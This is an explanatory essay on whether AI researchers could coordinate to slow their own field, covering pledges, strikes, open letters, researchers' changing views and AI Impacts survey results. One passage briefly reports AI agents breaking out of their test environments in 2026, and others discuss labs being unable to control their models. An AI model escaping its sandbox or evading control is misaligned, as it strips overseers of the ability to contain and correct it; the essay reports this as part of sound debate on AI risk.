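# AI researchers' concern about AI risk and their capacity to restrain their own field

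## What would it mean for AI researchers to restrain their own field?

Machine-learning researchers develop methods for computers to learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI) is based on their work. Some of them think this work carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Many of those researchers continue anyway, perhaps because they expect AI to do more good than harm, or because they see no point in stopping alone while everyone else continues.

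The second reason suggests a remedy. If enough of the people who build AI fear where it is going, perhaps they could hold back together, even though their employers profit from speed. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes this in a list of options that Grace thought people worried about AI had dismissed too quickly. Someone could help the researchers who believe their work might kill everyone to organise and stop doing it. She argued that caution is in the researchers' own interests, since they do not want to destroy the world, and that many of them already agree the danger is serious. In her experience, people had often accepted the argument without changing what they did. Grace did not claim to know that a slowdown would be wise, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved real thought.

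The obvious objection is that competing companies set the speed of AI development, not researchers. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on which researchers are meant.

### Who the researchers are

The phrase "AI researchers" covers at least four groups. The largest by far is people who publish at machine-learning conferences, and headlines about what "AI researchers" believe are usually based on surveys of this group. The biggest such conference, NeurIPS, drew about 26,000 people in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though attendance is only a rough guide to how many people do research.

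A much smaller group does research inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI safety specialists overlap with both groups. They study how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to detect when the systems don't. Some work in universities and non-profits, and others work in the labs alongside the people building the models that worry them. Many chose the subject because they were worried about AI, so their opinions are a poor guide to those of the whole field.

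Some company leaders are also scientists, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several founders of Anthropic. They can order a slowdown, or at least argue for one when the company is deciding, and they are also responsible for what happens to the company afterwards.

These differences matter because companies now do most of the work at the frontier. According to Stanford HAI, companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, universities made one, companies and universities together made five, and other bodies made two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations, so the count shows who builds prominent systems, not who has all the ideas. Academia still publishes far more research than industry. Among 2024 AI papers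 with known institutional affiliations, 68.1 percent came from academia and 11.5 percent from industry. Industry produced 19 of the hundred most-cited papers in 2022, but only six in 2024.

The researchers who are easiest to survey mostly don't train frontier models. A professor who gives up a dangerous line of research has little effect on OpenAI's next model. Refusal by a team that trains such models could have a large effect, but a poll of conference authors is weak evidence of what that team would do.

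Writers on AI activism have often included people other than AI researchers. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counted researchers, engineers, graduate students, campaigners and some technology workers, while Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, counted only researchers and engineers in corporate and academic labs. The broader definition takes in more successes, but also events like the Google walkout of November 2018, when 20,000 employees and contractors protested against sexual harassment. The walkout is some evidence of the power of technology staff, but little evidence of whether AI researchers would stop doing AI research. Belfield also observed that almost all these people are employees rather than owners, which is true under either definition, so restraint usually means withholding something from an employer.

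### Restraint that nobody orders

Self-coordination means joint restraint that researchers arrange among themselves, without an order from a government or an employer. It differs from an agreement between companies, in which executives commit their firms, and from regulation, in which a state binds everyone under its authority. In 2026 the labs mostly asked for a higher authority to impose restraint. OpenAI, for example, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

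Reis wants pressure from staff to complement regulation because governments may not want to constrain powerful technology companies. States draw military and economic strength from them, which gives states a reason to rely on these companies instead. Staff pressure can also take the form of a request for government action. More than a thousand employees of rival labs acted together without orders when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and they asked the US government for help.

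The forms of self-coordination run from nearly free to very expensive for the person who takes part.

Signing petitions and open letters requires the least sacrifice from researchers, at least when many sign. Publication norms, under which researchers agree not to publish results that would help someone build a dangerous system, require more. Grace suggests a journal that checks a result and announces that it exists without giving details, much as the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged to keep nuclear findings from Germany in the 1940s. However, secrecy alone is not restraint, because a lab that keeps its methods secret slows its rivals but not its own work. Companies released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, presumably largely for commercial reasons.

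Researchers can also refuse particular tasks, either individually or by temporarily striking together. Google DeepMind staff in Britain who were seeking a union in 2026 asked for an individual right to turn down projects on moral grounds. Fortune (2026) reported that their campaign also included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

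A pledge is a promise about future work, and a conditional pledge binds only if a stated number of others make the same promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge in which each signer would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough employees at every frontier lab had signed too. Until then, a website would show the running totals but keep the names secret. Signers could meet the promise by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

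Resignation is the form of restraint that requires the most personal sacrifice, and the least clearly collective one. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before any of his company shares vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). One resignation is not coordination, but it becomes part of the field's self-coordination if others follow or if it shows them that someone shares their concerns. Resignation can even leave the field's total effort unchanged if the researcher moves to another frontier lab. Coxon had made such a move earlier that year, leaving OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to To Vima.

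Some forms of restraint don't require a formal agreement. Grace points out that people often behave alike because they have the same reasons, or because they would be embarrassed to do otherwise. For example, people don't wear Victorian dress in the street, though no treaty forbids it. If building certain systems came to seem disreputable, some researchers would avoid the work even if they weren't especially afraid of it.

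### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is the loss of money, staff or position that a developer bears if it slows down while its rivals do not. Suppose a lab delays a release for six months because its newest model does things its staff cannot explain. Meanwhile, its rivals sell a better product. Customers switch, investors start asking questions, and researchers who want to work on the best system apply elsewhere. The lab would have lost much less if its rivals had also waited.

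The pressure affects even people who are neither greedy nor careless. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that no lab had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to keep scaling them at full speed for much longer. Pachocki also explained that OpenAI directs its research towards AI systems that improve AI systems because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This is what one would expect from a worried person who thinks that a lab which falls behind loses its influence over what happens next, though it can also be read as hypocrisy. Individual researchers face the same pressure on a smaller scale, since an engineer who quits a project may find that a colleague has taken it over by the following week.

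Grace thinks people overrate this pressure. She lists valuable technologies that the world has pursued slowly or hardly at all because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. The list shows that people can resist the profit motive. It is weaker evidence that researchers can coordinate to restrain themselves, because law or public distaste held back many of the technologies, as when the US banned human trials of strep A vaccines. The clearest example on the list of scientists halting their own work is early research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

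### Five links from worry to restraint

For researchers' fear to slow AI by way of self-coordination, five things have to be true:

1. Researchers are concerned about where AI is going.
2. They favour restraint as the response.
3. They know that others agree.
4. They will bear a cost to act on it.
5. Their action changes what companies do.

Any of the five can fail while the other four hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. That number is unreliable because the chances are surely not independent: people become more willing to take a risk when they see that their colleagues agree. But the calculation is still a reason to be careful with evidence about concern, which is the easiest of the five to collect evidence on.

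Concern also varies more among researchers than a single figure can show. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Half of the respondents were at or below that median, and some of them may not be worried at all. Others may worry about the field as a whole but think their own project is harmless.

People can fear AI without wanting to slow it down. Some conclude that a careful lab must develop advanced AI before a reckless one does. Pachocki argues that defenders will need much smarter models against other AI systems, which may be the best reason to keep training them quickly, though the essay also warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. Staff who share the same worry can also disagree about what to do. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are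 too unsafe* that insiders at the two companies disagreed over whether controlling their strongest unreleased models was a fixable problem or a reason to stop training new ones.

A majority of AI researchers could favour restraint and still do nothing if each thought they were alone. They would lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon complained that senior people in AI choose careful words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, then publicly agreed with him. Employees of Google and OpenAI had tried to solve the same problem over military uses of AI in an open letter, which TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees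 sign open letter* quotes. They accused the US government of playing their companies off against each other and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

Even when researchers know that others agree with them, those who walk out against a manager's wishes may lose their salary, unvested shares and a reputation for being easy to work with. Foreign staff in the United States can have more at stake. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* notes that holders of the H-1B work visa who lose their job have 60 days to find another sponsor. A person can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still decline to risk being sent home over a protest that might change nothing.

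Collective action by researchers might change nothing. In spring 2026 more than 580 Google employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, urged their chief executive to refuse a classified military AI contract, and Google signed it anyway, The Next Web reported. The employees knew that colleagues shared their concern and had put their names to the letter, but Google did not change course. Signing a letter risks little, though, and a strike might have gone differently. When DeepMind's British staff then asked the company to recognise their unions, it declined to do so voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Even if a company gives way, a competitor may take on the work. The labs may also come to need their researchers less. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its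 AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Restraint could come more directly from a lab's leaders, since a chief scientist who becomes convinced that the next model is too dangerous can get the company's attention without a strike. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share safety standards. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more work on security. The employees who spoke to Mills had less faith in relying on leaders because they feared that executives would put profits first.

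## How did AI researchers come to voice concern about their own field?

Scientists were writing about losing control of intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in the 1960s that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In the same decade I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, stated the worry in its most influential form. He argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could then design one better still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside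 science fiction, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

For the next forty years most AI researchers ignored the question. Programs that worked in the laboratory failed in everyday situations, funders lost interest, and researchers retreated to narrower problems such as vision and speech. Asking what would happen if AI surpassed people seemed silly when a machine could barely pick up a ball. That left the subject to outsiders, many of them transhumanists, who hope technology will let people exceed their biological limits. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher with roots in that movement, told The New Yorker that academics stayed away largely because they did not want to look like cranks.

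The field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the subject in 2008–09. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel, which met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic research in 1975. Most of the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Bart Selman, who co-organised it, remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". But David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, thought it would be hubris to claim 99 percent certainty of being safe for fifty years. Some panellists also feared that the meeting itself would cause unfounded alarm.

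### Four public statements

AI technology changed before researchers' opinions about it did. From about 2010, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, began to break records in one task after another. In late 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before machines could describe what is in a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs.

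In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico. Max Tegmark, the physicist who hosted the meeting, said someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights. But many participants agreed on an open letter, the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signers asked for more research on making AI systems reliable and good for society, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They praised AI's possible benefits at length and did not mention extinction.

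CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), published by a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January. The total eventually passed 11,000. The founders of DeepMind signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of an institute focused on the dangers of AI, also signed. LeCun and Yudkowsky could probably both sign because the letter was mild. It also required no sacrifice from researchers, and some gained by it. Elon Musk, another signer, gave $10 million for research grants on 15 January, as Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported at the time. Academics who might once have mocked the subject applied for the money.

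In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar, which produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Some bear directly on restraint. Under them, teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Developers should also plan for existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and strictly control systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could escalate rapidly. According to the article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others signed them. The principles don't define corner-cutting or provide for inspections or penalties, so a lab could endorse them and decide for itself whether it was complying.

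Public statements became blunter in 2023. In March, thousands of people signed a letter asking labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asked for much less but described the danger in far more frightening terms: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it to one sentence because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took these risks seriously.

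Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signers. Below them came the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, senior scientists from all three companies, and several professors at Chinese universities. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun had not signed. The executives' signatures made it much harder to dismiss concern about extinction as eccentric. But their companies went on training more powerful models, which shows how little signing required. A signer could sincerely want the world to treat the risk as a priority without promising to act on it first.

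In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 700 people had signed on the first day, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* adds that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too. The company executives it names are Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, not the heads of those labs.

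Even the statement's signers disagreed about what it called for. In the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball objected that it gave no details of how a moratorium would work. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out those details. That is a fair defence of a first step, but it implies that the details did not exist yet.

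The total later passed 134,000, but this is poor evidence about researchers because anyone could sign, and 5,000 of the names came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Over ten years, public statements went from calling for researchers to avoid "pitfalls" to calling for a technology to be prohibited, but signing one carried no more obligation than before. A lab researcher who signed in October 2025 could keep training larger models without breaking a promise.

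### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* is Bengio's unusually full account of how he came to voice concern. He had worked on AI since 1986 and for most of that time thought of it as pure science, too far from human abilities to threaten anyone. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book about losing control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument but still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way", because he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries.

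When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability his own research was trying to add to neural networks. He suspected that OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing power and data, without any new principle. That undermined his reason for thinking the danger was remote, and he revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

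Bengio found it easier to change his forecast than to accept what it implied about his career. He writes that researchers want to think of themselves as doing good, so they brush such thoughts aside or turn to reassuring arguments. He includes himself, and admits that bias may still affect his thinking now that he is worried.

Hinton, by contrast, was already pessimistic in 2015. That year, with a reporter listening, he told Bostrom that politicians would use AI to terrorise people and that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". But he did not expect AI of that kind before 2070. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

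By the time Hinton left Google in May 2023, he thought the threat was fairly close. Brown reports his reasons in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Then he saw that language models knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any person, with far fewer connections than a brain has. Copies of one model can also share what they learn. If one copy learns quantum mechanics, all of them know it, whereas a human teacher needs years to teach it to a single student. Hinton came to suspect that digital intelligence was better than biological intelligence.

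But Hinton told the same audience that stopping AI development might be rational but that expecting it to stop was naive, since companies and countries compete. He saw one reason for hope: an AI takeover would be bad for everyone, so everyone has a reason to cooperate in preventing it.

### The departures of February 2026

After Hinton, other researchers also left frontier labs with warnings. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products". In February 2026 several people left within days of each other, and CNN described a wave of departing staff raising the alarm, though their reasons had less in common than that suggests.

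Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He was vague about his employer, saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and describing pressure to set aside what matters most. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

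Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI that same week over advertising. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she feared that a company selling adverts could use this information to manipulate them. She did not object to adverts as such, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), and her concern was not about extinction. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI also left that week without explaining why.

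So the February departures are weak evidence of growing fear of extinction, but better evidence that some staff had lost confidence that their employers could put anything ahead of revenue and speed. This loss of confidence also matters for restraint, because staff who trust their leaders to stop in time have little reason to organise colleagues.

### Researchers who were not persuaded

LeCun used the same kind of technology as Hinton and Bengio and saw the same systems appear, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In 2023 he called existential fears "preposterous" and compared them to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had not changed his mind.

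His main reason is technical. LeCun thinks large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence because they learn from text and do not understand the physical world. They lack a "world model", which would let them predict the results of their actions and so plan. At an event reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars to build the alternative, so he has a financial stake in this view, as the heads of frontier labs have in theirs.

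LeCun also argues that no all-powerful AI system can appear overnight and take over, because AI improves gradually in many separate areas. He said this at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, where he opposed slowing development, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. With proper safety standards, he thought, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, he blamed poorly secured sandboxes, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. On this view, the remedy is better engineering rather than slowing the whole field.

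In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so someone who fears automated AI research could accept most of his description of today's systems and still be worried.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). He doesn't mind people discussing it, but he thinks it harms technology and young people when it dominates public debate. LeCun has similarly complained about the effect on teenagers' mental health, and called talk of extinction "extremely destructive" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

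Other critics fear AI, but for different reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks AI already does harm and poses many real risks. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse. The argument depends on attention being scarce, so that time a senator spends on extinction is taken away from fraud or surveillance. In 2015, Bostrom had the opposite worry, that researchers' new interest in privacy and unemployment would displace concern for the longer term. People worried about manipulation and people worried about extinction could still be allies on some measures. Both might want a lab to delay a release, for example, though they would probably disagree about when the delay should end.

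### Why did more researchers speak up?

One explanation is that AI's progress surprised them. The best evidence comes from forecasts people made before they changed their minds, because people can later misremember what they used to think. Hinton's forecast of 2070 was recorded in 2015, and he abandoned it after seeing language models. Bengio's account is similar, though it relies on his own recollection. Surprise cannot be the full explanation, because LeCun watched the same progress without changing his mind. Their reactions depended on what each thought AI still lacked. Bengio had thought it lacked deliberate reasoning, which GPT-4 seemed to be acquiring. LeCun thought it lacked a model of the physical world, so better reasoning in text does little to change his mind.

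Researchers also came to have less to lose by speaking out. Bostrom's remark about cranks and the AAAI panel's nervousness suggest that doing so could once harm a researcher's reputation, and the organisers of the 2023 statement set out to reduce that risk. A job could also be an obstacle. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about AI risk, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. But this explanation fits Bengio badly. He was already one of the most eminent people in the field, and he says that he had not taken the danger to heart, rather than that he was afraid to mention it.

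Statements are harder to interpret when speaking out is easier. Lichtenberg describes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, which leads more people to repeat it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It can also make agreement look wider than it is, so a run of new signatures may partly reflect people copying one another.

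The third possibility is that the people working in the field changed. Jordan, who believes something like this, says the alarm comes from young company staff, many with backgrounds in philosophy or the humanities, who live among people who routinely talk this way. He says he does not see it among researchers. His description doesn't fit the best-known cases. Hinton and Bengio had been in the field for decades, and at least ten prominent signers of the mild 2015 letter, including Russell, Horvitz and Ilya Sutskever, also signed the 2023 statement about extinction. New arrivals cannot explain why those people changed what they were willing to sign.

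They might still explain some of the worry inside the labs, which have hired heavily since 2015 and attract people who already care about AI safety. If Jordan is right, concern should be much more common among company staff than among university researchers. Open letters cannot show whether it is, because they leave out everyone who read the text and declined to sign.

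## What do surveys show about how worried researchers are and what they want done?

Surveys also reach people who don't sign open letters. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which suggests that a majority of AI researchers may now want restraint.

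Two earlier surveys found no such majority. In one, from October 2023, about a third of respondents preferred slower AI progress and slightly more preferred faster progress. In the other, a later survey that Tech Brew (2025) described in April of that year, four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent supported it.

Support for restraint has probably grown since 2023, but the rise from a third to four in ten to more than half can't show by how much, because the three questions were different. Someone content with today's speed can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" without wanting anybody to slow down. The 2026 result combines people who would slow development with people who would stop it, and it concerns only the frontier. A researcher who works on small models for reading medical scans could favour slowing the frontier without affecting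 their own work.

The surveys also reached different people. The one in Tech Brew appears to be a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. It had about 4,250 respondents but a response rate of only 4 percent, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that ran the 2023 survey. AI Impacts was defending its own methods when it made the comparison, but with a response rate that low, the views of people who replied could still differ a good deal from those of people who didn't.

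Just over half of the researchers in the survey Tech Brew described thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as people at most tasks. About a quarter disagreed. People who believe AGI is inevitable can still differ on how soon it should arrive, so a useful survey would ask about that separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a question of this kind from a survey by Severin Field. Respondents could say that we should never build AGI, build it eventually but not soon, build it soon but not as fast as possible, or develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. People who chose the third answer would count as opposing maximum speed, but few of them would join a strike to stop AGI.

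Expert panels are less useful for estimating the share of machine-learning researchers who want to slow AI down, because the two described here gather informed judgements about what AI may do and are not suitable samples for that estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel that answers questions every month. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with a strong forecasting record. In 2026 they predicted when AGI would arrive, what might block it and how AI would affect society. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 international experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

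### Are lab staff more worried than academics?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the closest test of Michael I. Jordan's claim that the alarm comes from young company staff. It reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers, some at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and others at universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of them named automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

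Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that automated research would lead to explosive growth. But four-fifths of a group of leading researchers shared the concern, so it was hardly confined to young outsiders. The interviewees agreed that AI might come to improve itself recursively, but disagreed about when this would happen and how to govern it. The disagreement about governance matters more for self-coordination, because people who share a fear can't act together until they agree on what to do.

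Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common an opinion is, but the AI Impacts surveys have far more respondents. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe was at least 5 percent among researchers in both industry and academia. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were. These results are evidence against Jordan's explanation as applied to the whole field, but weaker evidence about the frontier labs, because "industry" also includes researchers at banks, chip makers and carmakers.

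None of these samples represents the staff of the frontier labs. More than a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so at least that many were willing to ask for a slower pace, but the signatures don't show what share of their colleagues agrees. A poll with a good response rate among the few thousand people who train frontier models would be more useful for judging whether researchers could restrain the field than another large survey of conference authors.

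### How AI Impacts surveyed conference authors

Most older claims about what "AI researchers" believe come from the AI Impacts surveys. Katja Grace, who wrote the essay on slowing down AI, has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 the group still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the latest published results are from the 2023 survey.

For the first two surveys, the researchers invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, another major machine-learning conference. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that almost all the questions stayed the same, so the years can be compared. In 2023 the researchers added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 authors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 people took part, 15 percent of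 those contacted. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, a response rate of 17 percent.

A response rate of 15 percent is ordinary for a survey of this size, but the results could be biased if worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying people $50 and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It later checked whether people with a special interest in the subject had skewed the results. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

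That check is fairly convincing evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5 percent, but it can't show that the people who ignored the invitation think the same as those who accepted it. AI Impacts acknowledges that women were about a third less likely than average to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would make the field look less worried than it is.

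How respondents are recruited matters to a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who were not randomly sampled and answered an adapted version of one of the AI Impacts questions. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was about 50 percent, ten times the AI researchers' figure.

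### What the 5 percent median leaves out

The best-known result comes from a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapidly increasing human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

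A median of 5 percent means that the respondent in the middle of the range gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance, not that 5 percent of researchers expect one. The median also gives almost no information about the answers at either end. Out of every hundred respondents in 2023, 42 gave such an outcome less than a 5 percent chance, 20 gave it at least 5 but less than 10 percent, and 38 gave it 10 percent or more. The median would still have been 5 percent if those 38 had all answered 90 percent, or if the 42 least worried had all answered zero.

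For joint restraint, the most and least worried researchers may matter more than those in the middle. A conditional pledge needs enough people worried enough to give something up, but it can work without the median researcher if the worried ones work in the right places. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, found that the share who saw at least a 50 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022, while the median did not change.

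Over the same six years, the median probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 percent. On average, respondents in 2022 gave a 50 percent chance to good or extremely good outcomes, 31 percent to bad or extremely bad ones, and most of the rest to a neutral one.

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed all came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022, conference authors gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2060; in 2023, they moved that date up to 2047. But the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome from it fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent.

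Some of that fall could be due to who answered, since about a quarter of the 2022 participants dropped out before the end, compared with 5 percent in 2023. The wider range of conferences probably matters less, because in 2023 the NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers as the rest. These data show no sign that the typical author became more worried in 2023, as Hinton and Bengio did. At least in the first year, the most famous converts influenced public discussion more than they influenced the average opinion of their colleagues.

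"Extremely bad" could include disasters well short of extinction, so in 2022 AI Impacts began asking some respondents about extinction directly. In both years, the median respondent put the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 percent. A separate question about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" had a median answer of 10 percent in 2022.

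Those answers don't show that researchers think losing control of AI is twice as dangerous as AI in general. That would be inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, and only about 150 answered each in 2022. People also favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a few of them change their answers. In 2023, 47 percent of those asked the general question put the chance at 10 percent or more, as did 51 percent of those asked about control. The two groups had nearly the same opinions, but only the second group's median reached 10 percent, because just over half of that group gave an answer that high.

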